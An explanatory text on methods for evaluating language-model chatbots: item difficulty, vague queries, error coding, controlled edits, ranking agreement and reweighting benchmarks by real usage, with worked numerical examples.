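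Across 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items, few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination (a) of 1, and can't be guessed, a model of ability 3 has an 88% chance of answering it correctly. The benchmarks therefore had few items that could separate the best models.

An item is most informative about a model that has about an even chance of answering it correctly. In the basic formula, an item's information is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, this is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.048 when P is 95%, so one well-matched item provides as much information as five to six easy ones. Zhou and colleagues ranked strong models on the 1,000 most informative items and compared the result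 with a ranking based on people's votes. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed, was 0.90 for the selected items, up from 0.24 for all the items. These values imply that only seven models were compared, and that the selected items ordered 20 of the 21 pairs as the votes did, while the full set ordered 13 that way.

The difficulty estimate for any single item in this study is very uncertain. The study tested only 12 models, so the method estimates four properties of each item from 12 right or wrong answers. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adding uncertainty estimates for ability and difficulty to the original method.

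### Where each item separates weaker from stronger models

Another way to measure a question's difficulty is to rank models from weakest to strongest and find where their answers go from mostly wrong to mostly right. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) rank six models by their overall performance on a benchmark and ask each model every question 20 times. For each question, they then fit a curve to the share of correct answers, requiring that the curve never fall from one model to the next stronger one.

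The boundary position is the point where the curve has completed half its rise, on a scale from 0 (the weakest model) to 1 (the strongest). The boundary width is the distance over which the curve goes from one quarter to three quarters of its rise. Suppose the six models answer an item correctly 0%, 10%, 10%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the time. Half the rise is complete midway between the third and fourth models, so the position is 0.5. The width is about 0.13, so the item sharply separates the three weaker models from the three stronger ones. An item on which accuracy climbs by 20 points with each model has the same position but a width of 0.5.

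This method doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve, and it tests whether stronger models do better on each item. Hu and colleagues flag an item when its results depart from that pattern more than chance would readily explain. They repeated the analysis with three different groups of models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items flagged, lowest to highest among the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 4.3% to 8.2% |
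| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 3.8% to 28.1% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 26.8% to 31.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 48.2% to 57.6% |

A single scale from weak to strong models doesn't describe the results well on about half the GPQA items. Some flagged items had faulty answer keys or duplicate options, but a flag can also mean that a weaker model has a particular strength.

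The range for GSM8K shows how much the result depends on the researcher's choice of models. The lowest figure comes from six models of one family, Qwen2.5, and the highest from a mixture of families. Even within one family, using three models instead of six changed whether an item was flagged for between about 5% and 34% of items. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the fitted curve was flat for 62% of items with the main group of models, so those items have no boundary to find. An item's position on this scale therefore applies to the models tested and may not hold for others.

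### Discovery Bench and the vagueness of a query

A designer can try to set a question's difficulty in advance instead of estimating it after the test. Garg and Pedapudi (2026), in *Frontier and Center*, describe how their team at Google does this with Discovery Bench, which tests a data agent that has to find the right tables among thousands before it can answer a question. The designers make each question vaguer or more specific by removing or adding informative words. Their account is a Google blog post about Google's own agent, and it doesn't report how many questions they used or how uncertain the scores are.

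Surprisal measures a query's vagueness as the uncertainty about the right table that remains after reading the query. If a query leaves eight equally likely tables, the right one has a probability of 1/8 and the surprisal is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Adding a word that rules out the other seven reduces the surprisal to zero.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of returned tables that are right) and recall (the share of right tables that the agent returns):

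F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

If a question needs two tables and the agent returns ten, including both it needs, precision is 20%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.33. A low F1 can therefore mean that the agent found every table it needed but also returned many it didn't. That may well be the case here, since the team built the agent to favor recall.

| Version of the questions | F1 |
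|---|---|
| High ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Neutral wording | 0.76 |
| Medium ambiguity | 0.81 |
| Low ambiguity | 0.78 |

One question is about changes in the altitude of satellite 48445 "using TLE history". TLE is a format for orbital data, and the term appears in the name of the correct table. The agent scored 1.00 with the neutral wording and 0.00 with the vague wording, which drops "TLE". A benchmark with only the neutral version would have counted this question as solved.

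The zero is hard to interpret. Garg and Pedapudi note that the vaguer question also fits tables of atmospheric density, precise orbits and orbital decay. If so, an agent that returns one of these may have given a reasonable answer to the question it received. But the answer key still contains only the original table, much as the key in GSM-NoOp stayed the same when an added clause changed the problem.

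The team then made two sets of vague versions. For the first, a language model chose which words to change. For the second, the choice depended on TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives a word more weight if it is common in one document and rare in the rest. On high-ambiguity questions, the agent scored about 0.34 in the first set and about 0.85 in the second.

Garg and Pedapudi conclude that the second set is more robust. If they are right, the steep fall in the table comes largely from the less reliable questions. The second set has a problem too, because its very vague questions were apparently no harder for this agent than the originals (0.85, against 0.76 for the neutral wording). The number of bits describes a query's wording and the documents it might match, while difficulty also depends on how the agent searches. Difficulty levels are calibrated only once the designer has checked them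 against how systems perform, and these levels haven't passed that check, since results from the two generators differ by half the scale.

### A ladder on which the middle rung was hardest

*EduExplain* (Ahmed, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 321 questions based on science textbooks used in Indian schools. A language model wrote the questions from one, two or three concepts, such as photosynthesis, and people reviewed them. The system has to return a small set of passages, figures or exercises that together explain the answer. Its score is the F1 between that set and the closest set that the benchmark accepts. One would expect questions with more concepts to be harder.

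| Concepts | Questions | F1 | Share about misconceptions or asking for a visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 | 0.481 | 11% |
| Two | 57 | 0.334 | 33% |
| Three | 104 | 0.499 | 14% |

Questions with three concepts were no harder than those with one, and questions with two were the hardest. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of question in each group. The two-concept group has many more of the two hardest kinds, which are questions that express a misconception, such as "Do plants get food from the soil?", and questions that ask for a diagram. A question based on a misconception shares few words with the passage that corrects it, so the search tends to miss that passage.

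The published scores suggest that this explains only part of the dip. Misconception and visual questions averaged about 0.31, and all the others about 0.49. If that were the only difference between the groups, two-concept questions would score about 0.43 and one-concept questions about 0.47, a gap of 4 points rather than the actual 15. The two-concept questions also had fewer accepted sets (an average of 1.6, compared with 2.6 for one concept), which makes a close match less likely. Chance may have contributed too, since there were only 57 questions. The number of concepts didn't predict difficulty, so labeling the groups easy, medium and hard on that basis would have been wrong for two of them.

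*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests agents on simulated scientific discovery, similarly attributes the difficulty of its tasks less to the number of decisions an agent has to make than to the kind of work involved, such as using evidence the agent gathered several stages earlier.

### Putting real and structured queries on one scale

A random sample of real queries shows how hard users' queries are. Benchmark builders lose this information when they keep only the hard ones. But if most queries are easy, a random sample may contain very few hard ones.

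Benchmark designers can set the difficulty of structured queries. *NOLLI* (2026), which presents a set of English and Korean puzzles, adjusted its puzzle generators until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the puzzles, depending on the tier. All 51 tiers that were tuned directly came within 10 percentage points of their targets, and new puzzles from a sample of the same generators were about as difficult. However, the tiers reflect difficulty for Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might solve nearly every puzzle in all three. They also don't show whether any user's request is as hard as a puzzle in the hardest tier.

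Anchoring connects the two kinds of set by including some of the same items in both. For example, one group of chatbots might answer the students' queries and another the designer's, with 20 of the students' queries included in both sets. The analyst estimates difficulty separately for each set, fixing a = 1 and setting zero at the average ability of the group that answered it. The 20 shared queries have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the first scale and −0.8 on the second. Because the queries are the same, the second group of chatbots must be more able by 1.2. Adding 1.2 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale puts both sets on the first. A designed query with a difficulty of 1.5 on the second scale has a difficulty of 2.7 on the first, and the university can check whether any student's query is that hard.

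If the queries also differ in discrimination, the two scales may have different units, so the analyst has to match the spread of the shared queries' difficulties as well as their average. The shared queries should range widely in difficulty, because 20 easy ones would show little about how the scales line up at the hard end. Their difficulties should also shift by about the same amount. If most shift by around 1.2 and one shifts by 3, the second group may have seen that query in training, and the analyst should investigate before using it.

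The shared queries need to keep exactly the same wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translations of the same mathematics problems and finds that an item's discrimination in one language barely predicts its discrimination in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.10. Rewording a query within one language is a smaller change, but it could still alter how the item behaves. (Some papers use "anchor" for a small set of items that stands in for a whole benchmark. As *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) notes, that is different from an item that links two scales.)

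Models can also serve as the link, because one can usually run every model on every item, whereas few people would sit every version of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts separate parts of a benchmark on one scale by matching the average and spread of the same models' results on each part. To do the same, the university would run all the candidate chatbots on both the students' queries and the designer's.

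Either kind of link requires both sets to measure the same ability. If the chatbots that do best on the designer's queries do worst on the students', adding or multiplying by a constant won't align the two scales, and a designed query's position will be little help in judging how hard students' queries are.

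## Finding out why a model fails

A difficulty scale can show that a query is hard without showing why. *Would this change your answer?* traces one wrong answer to its explanation. In the paper, Google's Gemma-3-27B explains a 50-line animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds the result down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it can return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9.

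Gemma may have failed because it is bad at this kind of arithmetic, because the script is too long for it, or because the names "max" and "min", which suggest the ends of a range, misled it. Reading the transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That requires comparing this query with many other real queries or with an edited version of it.

### Coding errors in real conversations

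Developers who have logs usually start by reading transcripts and coding them, or labeling each error by kind. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) coded 900 conversations between 35 chatbots and their users, who were mostly students. College teachers had set up the chatbots by writing instructions. The researchers took most of their 29 codes from earlier research and added two after reading the conversations. Two of the researchers coded samples by hand to calibrate a language model, which then coded the full set.

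The chatbots skipped a step that the teacher required in 53.8% of conversations, overloaded the student with information or questions in 37.1%, and gave incorrect content in only 10.1%. A benchmark that checked only facts would have missed most of these failures. But the percentages don't describe a typical chatbot. Five chatbots account for 56.4% of the conversations, so one popular chatbot with many required steps could raise the first figure considerably.

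Liu and colleagues then wrote extra instructions aimed at the six most common codes. They randomly assigned 200 college students to use ten of the chatbots with or without these instructions. The average number of targeted errors per conversation fell from 1.406 to 0.489. Because assignment was random, the instructions probably caused the fall. The experiment doesn't show which instructions reduced the errors, because the students got all of them or none, and it doesn't explain why the chatbots skipped steps.

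Researchers can also build the list of codes from the transcripts. In open coding, they label whatever they notice and then group the labels into broader categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five language models and some seed concepts from earlier research for this first stage, and arrived at 51 concepts.

Some codes name the cause of a failure. *Mind the Goal* (2025), which covers about 10,000 conversations with an assistant for office workers, has seven "root cause" codes, including misunderstanding the request, retrieving the wrong documents and a system error. *Demystifying Deep Search* complains that a web agent's overall pass rate hides this kind of detail. Still, each code is a hypothesis about the cause. A coder who marks "Timetable?" as a retrieval error hasn't established whether the search is poor or the query is too vague.

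One mistake can also lead to others. An agent that analyzes the wrong variable will probably draw the wrong conclusion too, and counting both errors would count one fault twice. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) avoids this by recording only the first error in each wrong answer. It then divides the number of errors of each type by the number of questions on which that type could occur. If only ten questions in a benchmark involve a relationship between variables, and a model gets the relationship wrong in five, the rate is 50%, however many other questions there are.

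Coders also have to agree, and the simple percentage of agreement can be misleading for rare errors. Suppose two coders each apply a code to a random 5% of conversations. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, almost always because neither used the code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.76 for two experts on 330 cases. Kappa was 0.88 on whether a group of agents had suppressed a correct minority view, but 0.65 on whether deference to authority had distorted the reasoning.

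Observable signs may be easier to agree on than judgments about reasoning. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* used models to code transcripts. One coding method never produced satisfactory agreement, while the most successful one used signals such as a user expressing frustration. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the codes right, since two models may make the same mistake.

### Comparing groups of real queries

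After categorizing some failures, a developer might notice that many of the failed queries are short. To find out whether short queries fail more often than others, the developer also needs to count the short queries that succeeded. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) examines programs that identify how the people and organizations named in a sentence are related. For each suspected cause of errors, it groups the sentences that share that feature, including those the program got right, and checks whether the group's error rate is above average. It then rewrites the sentences to remove the feature and checks whether the program's answers change.

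The rewriting matters because a difference between groups of queries can have another cause. Suppose a university examines 100 short and 100 long queries from its chatbot's logs, and some need live data, such as whether today's lecture is canceled.

| | Needs live data | Doesn't need live data | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 of 80 fail (50%) | 2 of 20 fail (10%) | 42 of 100 fail (42%) |
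| Long | 10 of 20 fail (50%) | 8 of 80 fail (10%) | 18 of 100 fail (18%) |

Short queries fail more than twice as often as long ones because more of them need live data. Length itself has no effect. This is confounding, in which a second feature varies along with the one being studied and accounts for the difference. If the university asked students to write longer queries, the queries would fail just as often.

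The university can discover this by comparing short and long queries within each column, but it can adjust only for features it has recorded. The need for live data might itself be a proxy for another feature, such as whether a query is about a particular building, and the university can't rule that out from this table. Recording more features divides the queries into smaller groups, until each has too few to compare.

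### Changing one feature and holding the rest constant

The designer of a structured set can avoid the problem by pairing each short query with a longer version of the same request, so that either both need live data or neither does. In this example, the short and long versions would each fail 42% of the time, and the designer would correctly conclude that length doesn't matter.

Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, use such pairs to study questions about tables. Each question comes with two versions of its table and has the same correct answer for both. In the structured version, every kind of fact has its own column. In the semi-structured version, a text column replaces some of those columns and gives their contents in sentences, such as "This lamp is in the furniture category and costs $40." GPT-4o chose suitable columns and drafted sentence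 templates, which the researchers lightly corrected.

The tests covered three language models that read the table directly, two systems that write and run a query in the database language SQL, and two hybrids that combine the two approaches.

| System | Approach | Structured | Semi-structured | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reads the table | 45.37% | 41.93% | 3.44 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Reads the table | 52.07% | 50.78% | 1.29 |
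| Qwen3-235B | Reads the table | 38.20% | 36.70% | 1.50 |
| LLM-NL2SQL | Writes SQL | 69.14% | 38.65% | 30.49 |
| XiYan | Writes SQL | 69.55% | 24.08% | 45.47 |
| H-STAR | Hybrid | 49.48% | 47.14% | 2.34 |
| Weaver | Hybrid | 62.19% | 57.70% | 4.49 |

A controlled comparison like this one shows that the edit changed the outcome for these systems on these questions. The study also offers evidence of how the edit made the SQL systems fail. For example, one question is about the ten suppliers with the largest account balances, but the semi-structured table has no balance column, so the systems return wrong results or stop with a missing-column error. The study has no comparable evidence to explain GPT-4o's smaller drop, and the accuracy figures don't show what happened inside the model.

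The contrast also can't show how often the problem arises in real use. If only a tenth of a company's tables stored facts in sentences, XiYan's average loss at that company would be about 4.5 points, assuming the questions were otherwise similar.

Zhang and colleagues also sort their 1,628 questions into seven groups that differ in table length, number of tables needed, question complexity and column label quality. Comparisons between these groups are weaker evidence, because the questions are no longer paired. With structured tables, LLM-NL2SQL answered 87.37% of simple questions about short tables with clean labels and 24.26% of simple questions about short tables with incomplete labels. But the first group comes from a curated collection of databases and the second from real web tables, so the groups differ in much more than their labels.

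Gemini-2.5-flash did better on questions that need several tables (59.03%) than on those that need one (46.81%). The two kinds of question come from different datasets, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than the number of tables.

The comparison of short and long tables is fairer, because the complex questions about single tables all come from one dataset. With structured tables, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 46.90% on short tables to 21.32% on long ones, while LLM-NL2SQL's fell from 74.77% to 62.55%. The short and long sets still contain different tables and questions. A designer could test the effect of length directly by adding irrelevant rows to the short tables.

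### Which ambiguities search agents notice

DiscoBench contains 211 questions that each take several searches to answer. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe making 463 changes of four kinds to clear questions. Each change replaced a detail with a vague or false one, much as Discovery Bench's designers removed informative words.

| Kind of ambiguity | Number | Example |
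|---|---|---|
| Entity | 176 | A company's game that "won an award", when two of its games did |
| Factual inaccuracy | 125 | "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname for the Netherlands |
| Version | 109 | A match in March or April, when the player came on as a substitute in two |
| Criteria | 53 | A city with a top-three beer festival, either in China or worldwide |

An agent can search, answer, or get the missing detail by asking a user simulated by a language model. Agents often noticed factual inaccuracies more easily than ambiguous entities or criteria. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because a false detail conflicts with the search results, while a vague one leads to a plausible candidate. For example, an agent that picks the wrong game can still find a publisher for it without seeing any sign of the mistake in the results.

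Asking models to watch for ambiguity improved their detection of it more than the accuracy of their answers. Across ten models, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Removing the ambiguity had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 26.8 to 40.2 points across the five models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.8% to 81.0%, eliminating about two-thirds of its failures. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 16.1% to 42.9%, eliminating only about a third, so most of its failures had other causes. However, some of the gain may come from easier searching, because the clearer questions also contain better search terms.

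Tao and colleagues also grouped the agents' attempts by behavior. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of the ambiguous points. Those that guessed after three or fewer searches got past 56.5%, and those that guessed after more searches got past 51.9%. The researchers describe continuing to search without asking the user as a major failure mode.

Asking probably helps, since the user's reply contains a clue. But the 4.6-point difference between the two kinds of guessing isn't good evidence that extra searching does harm. The agents chose how long to search, and they may well have searched longer at the harder points. The university's logs have the same kind of confounding. A fairer test would vary the number of searches allowed at the same points.

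The designers introduced every ambiguity, so the scores don't show how often people ask ambiguous questions or whether real users would reply as helpfully as the simulated one.

### Searching for groups of failures automatically

Designers can test only the features they think of. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for features they haven't thought of. The method starts with questions that a model gets wrong on an existing benchmark. A second model then writes new questions, either on topics the search hasn't covered or as small variations on a question already tried. This second model can search the web and run code to establish the correct answers.

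The program chooses which question to build on by giving each candidate the score

failure rate + β × √(log N/n).

The failure rate is the share of new questions built on the current question that the model got wrong. N is the number of times the program has built on the previous question in the chain, n is the number of times it has built on the current one, and β sets how strongly it favors less explored questions. If β is 0.5 and N is 20, a question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores about 0.87, and one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores about 1.11. The program builds on the second question, despite its lower failure rate, because it has tried that question less often.

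A model then describes each error, and a clustering program groups failures whose questions and errors are similar. Another model looks for what the failures in a group have in common by comparing typical failures, failures at the edge of the group and similar questions that the tested model got right.

With 500 test questions per model, this method found 10 groups of failures for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 4 from existing benchmark questions. But for the five models where Huang and colleagues report the figure, 31.7% to 50.5% of failures did not fit any group. People who checked a sample of the questions found that 93.6% had correct answer keys. But a wrong key can make a right answer look like a failure, so wrong keys may account for a larger share of the failures than of the questions.

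The search's failure rates tell us little about how often a model fails in real use, because the search is designed to move toward questions that cause failures. The rates also depend on which model writes the questions. On average, Gemini-2.5-flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 56% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B.

One group of GPT-5.2's failures concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail in the spectra that chemists use to study molecules with unpaired electrons. This may be a real weakness, but few students will ask a university chatbot about it. Developers could keep the search for failures closer to their users' concerns by starting from those users' queries instead of a benchmark. They would still have to count how often users ask questions like the ones the search finds.

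### From one failed query to its importance in use

A developer can combine the two kinds of evidence by starting with a real query that failed and editing it. *Would this change your answer?* does this for the mistake about randomNum. The researchers sampled 30 answers to the original request, and Gemma misstated the range in 26. When they renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

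The script was just as long and the arithmetic just as hard, so neither length nor difficulty alone can explain the original failure. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma was apparently relying on names that suggest a range instead of following the calculation.

The study automates this work. A model searches the answers for unexpected behavior, and an agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, at a cost of about $1 to $2. Some edits are hard to interpret because they change several things at once. Some behavior is unstable, as when a trivial edit changes a character's name in the answer from Sarah to Anna. The researchers filter out such cases when they build their evaluation set.

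The resulting explanations predict how the model will respond to edits, but they don't describe its internal computation. None of the three tools tested for reading a model's internal activity helped another model predict which edits would change the behavior.

The study tests explanations, so a developer who wants to know how much a problem matters needs another step. Suppose a chatbot usually fails on a student's query about "LinAlg" but succeeds when the developer changes this to "Linear Algebra". The developer should then expand the course abbreviations in a random sample of queries that contain them. The effect on the first query is probably larger than average, because the developer chose that query after seeing it fail.

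The developer then counts how common such abbreviations are in the logs. If the share of queries with the feature is f, and removing it lowers their failure rate from p₁ to p₀, the feature accounts for

f × (p₁ − p₀)

failures per query. If 90 of 600 randomly chosen queries contain an abbreviation, f is 15%. If expanding the abbreviations lowers the failure rate by 40 points on average, they account for 0.15 × 0.40, or about 6 failures per 100 queries. The 95% interval for f is roughly 12% to 18%, which alone makes the answer anywhere from about 5 to 7, before allowing for uncertainty in the 40 points.

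### Differences that arise by chance

Repeating each query matters because a model can give different answers to the same query. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs, so a useless edit tried once would appear to fix the problem about 13% of the time. If five useless edits were each tried once, the chance that at least one would appear to work is about 51%.

Even 30 runs per version leave a good deal of uncertainty. If both versions fail about half the time, the difference between their observed failure rates has a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* therefore counts an edit as changing the behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15. It excludes the results in between.

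Search agents' results also vary because the web and the search engine change. Tao and colleagues recommend testing all agents within a short period, saving the search results where possible, and inspecting a failure before blaming the model. Chen, Ma and colleagues argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that live search also makes it impossible to isolate the effect of retrieval. With a fixed collection of documents, a tester can give the model the right document and see whether it still fails.

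Small differences between groups can also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that putting facts into sentences can help with simple questions, because Weaver's accuracy rose by 3.16 points in one group. That group has 95 questions, so Weaver answered three more correctly. Even if only those three results changed, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. GPT-4o's gain of 1.06 points amounts to one more correct answer.

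The more groups a researcher compares, the more such differences will turn up. Zhang and colleagues run 28 significance tests on their groups of questions, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, about 1.4 tests would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0018 here. Of the 23 results below 0.05, only the finding that H-STAR does better with incomplete column labels than with clean ones (p = 0.035) fails this stricter test. However, the correction deals only with chance, and the other 22 results still compare groups made up of different questions.

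A developer who reads logs until a pattern stands out has also made many comparisons, usually without counting them, and so cannot calculate a correction. It is safer to look for patterns in half of the logs and test them on the other half.

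## Checking whether the two kinds of test agree

A university can test several chatbots on both its students' own queries and a designer's structured set. If the results agree, the university has better grounds for using the designer's queries to decide what to fix. But agreement can mean that the scores are equal, that the chatbots rank in the same order, that each chatbot has the same strengths and weaknesses, or that the university would make the same decision with either set.

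### Four kinds of agreement

Here are invented scores for four chatbots:

| Chatbot | Designer's queries | Students' queries |
|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | 64% |
| Q | 78% | 66% |
| R | 70% | 55% |
| S | 61% | 43% |

Every chatbot scores 12 to 18 points lower on the students' queries than on the structured ones. Both tests rank the chatbots in the same order, except that P and Q change places.

Whether that change matters depends on the decision. If P costs twice as much as Q and the university wouldn't pay double for a 4-point advantage, it buys Q whichever set it uses. The two sets can also lead to different decisions when they rank chatbots the same way. P, R and S come in the same order on both sets, but if the university requires a score of at least 70% to launch a chatbot, P and R pass on the designer's queries and no chatbot passes on the students'.

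Overall scores can also hide differences in what goes wrong. A chatbot might score 60% on both sets but fail mostly on unanswerable queries in one and on one-word queries in the other. A developer who relied on the designer's set would fix the wrong problem. Another chatbot might score 10 points lower on every type of real query than on the matching type of designed query. Its scores would differ, but the developer could use either set to find its weakest type of query.

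### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree by looking at every pair of systems. If C pairs come in the same order in both rankings, D pairs come in opposite orders, and there are n systems with no ties, then

τ = (C − D)/(n(n − 1)/2).

Four chatbots make six pairs. The two sets give the same order for five pairs and the opposite order for one, P and Q. The value of τ is the difference between those two counts divided by the number of pairs, which is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

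This is weak evidence of agreement, because four chatbots can be ranked in only 24 orders. One of those orders matches the designer's ranking exactly, and three reverse a single pair. If the students' queries ranked the chatbots at random, τ would therefore be at least 0.67 one time in six.

Noisy scores cause the opposite problem, making two good tests seem to disagree. Suppose two chatbots would get 75% and 72% right on an unlimited supply of queries. On a sample of 200, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points if their mistakes are unrelated, so the weaker chatbot scores higher about a quarter of the time. Two such samples would rank the chatbots differently in about three-eighths of cases (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), even though they measure the same thing.

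*STRABLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for models that analyze tables, calculates that the expected τ between two independent benchmarks of this kind rises toward 1 as both grow. Once the benchmarks are large, the rate of increase depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. A low τ between two small benchmarks may therefore mean only that two of the models are about equally good.

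One remedy is to give each model a range of possible ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) do this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* by testing every pair of models for a reliable difference. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models reliably better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number reliably worse.

They applied this to 15 models that had answered questions on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with each question worded in 100 ways. They could clearly distinguish the models when they counted every answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects a test might include, the ranges overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. Differences between subjects affected the ranking more than differences in wording did. For a university, it therefore matters more whether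 its two sets cover the same topics than how many rewordings each contains.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest choosing a margin below which a difference is too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points, P and Q count as equivalent on both of the university's sets, which removes the only disagreement between the rankings.

*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict what happens when a company changes something, reports a comparison with more systems. It ranks 12 models on the benchmark and on real changes, and the two rankings have a Spearman's ρ of 0.92. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks and also runs from −1 to 1. When the researchers shuffled the real-change scores 10,000 times, almost no shuffle produced a ρ that high (p = 0.0002).

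Even so, one model ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on the real changes, where the models ranked fourth to eighth had nearly equal scores. The result also depended on two changes at US banks. When these were excluded, ρ was 0.73.

The researchers checked whether simpler guides would rank the models as well. Ranking by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, and a public leaderboard based on people's votes put 60% in the right order. Adding 1 to a τ and dividing by 2 gives the same kind of percentage, so the university's τ of 0.67 means 83% of pairs were in the right order.

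Even published benchmarks on the same subject rank some pairs of models differently. *Benchmark^2* (2026) finds a τ of about 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and other mathematics benchmarks. At 0.62, two benchmarks rank about one pair in five in opposite orders.

### Reweighting by real use

Systems can rank differently on two test sets just because the sets contain different mixtures of queries. Reweighting corrects for this by weighting each cell of the structured set by its share of real use. In the invented example below, a query is unanswerable if no document answers it, and a system should say so.

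| Cell | Model A | Model B | Share of structured set | Share of real queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, answerable | 90% | 70% | 25% | 10% |
| Short, answerable | 60% | 66% | 25% | 50% |
| Long, unanswerable | 70% | 55% | 25% | 5% |
| Short, unanswerable | 30% | 40% | 25% | 35% |

With equal weights, A leads by 62.5% to 57.75%. To reweight, multiply each cell's score s by its share w of real queries and add the results:

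reweighted score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

A's weighted average is 0.10 × 90 + 0.50 × 60 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.35 × 30, or 53%. B's is 56.75%, so B now leads. A is better at long queries, but students seldom write them.

The university can also check how far off the shares would have to be to change the result. If the balance of answerable and unanswerable queries stays the same within each length, B leads whenever more than about 71% of queries are short. An estimate of 85% from a random sample of 200 queries has a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%, so sampling error is unlikely to reverse the ranking. When nobody knows the real shares, an evaluator can try many sets of weights. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) proposes this as a consistency check, after finding that unequal weights can significantly change comparisons between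 models.

Pollsters and epidemiologists have long used similar adjustments, and *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to machine learning. It weights each test item by its group's share of the target data divided by that group's share of the test set. In the example, each short answerable query gets a weight of 50/25, or 2, and each long unanswerable one gets 5/25, or 0.2. The method needs correct answers only for the test set, so the university doesn't have to grade any answers to students' queries, although someone has to search the documents to find out which queries are answerable.

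Reweighting assumes that a system performs equally well on structured and real queries within the same cell. That assumption fails if the real queries differ in some other way that affects performance, such as having more spelling mistakes. Reweighting also can't help with a cell that the structured set lacks. If some students write in Polish and every structured query is in English, reweighting the English queries won't show how the chatbot handles Polish.

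Chen and colleagues have users of their method choose the features they expect to affect performance, rather than add every recorded feature, because features with no effect can leave cells empty needlessly. When the chosen features captured the whole difference between the two datasets, the method's error was as low as a third of that of standard methods.

The real shares may also depend on which model people use. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an old and a new model that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. The new model also succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%, so the new model does at least as well on any fixed set of queries. But its routine drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder requests.

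In a live test with 100 users per model, everyone starts with a routine request. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. The old model looks better because it succeeds on 83.3% of these requests, compared with 72.2% for the new model.

The new model would have scored 87.8% on the old model's second-round requests, a lead of 4.4 points. The harder requests lowered its score by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind. Li shows that a fixed set and a live test are certain to rank two models the same way if the new model's lead on the same queries is large enough. The required lead depends on how much the mix of queries changes and how unevenly the new model performs across them. A company can estimate both from past data before deciding whether it needs a live test.

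In this example, the old model has a higher success rate in the live test because it discourages users from making difficult requests. The rate is accurate, but a company that chose by it would pick a model that is no better at any kind of request.

### Explaining the gap that remains

Suppose that model A from the reweighting example scores 45% on the students' own queries. Its equally weighted score was 62.5%, so the gap is 17.5 points. Reweighting lowers the score to 53%, which accounts for 9.5 points of the gap. The mix of lengths and answerability can't explain the other 8 points.

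| Possible cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted factor | Many real queries need live data, but no designed query does | Add this feature to the cells and reweight again |
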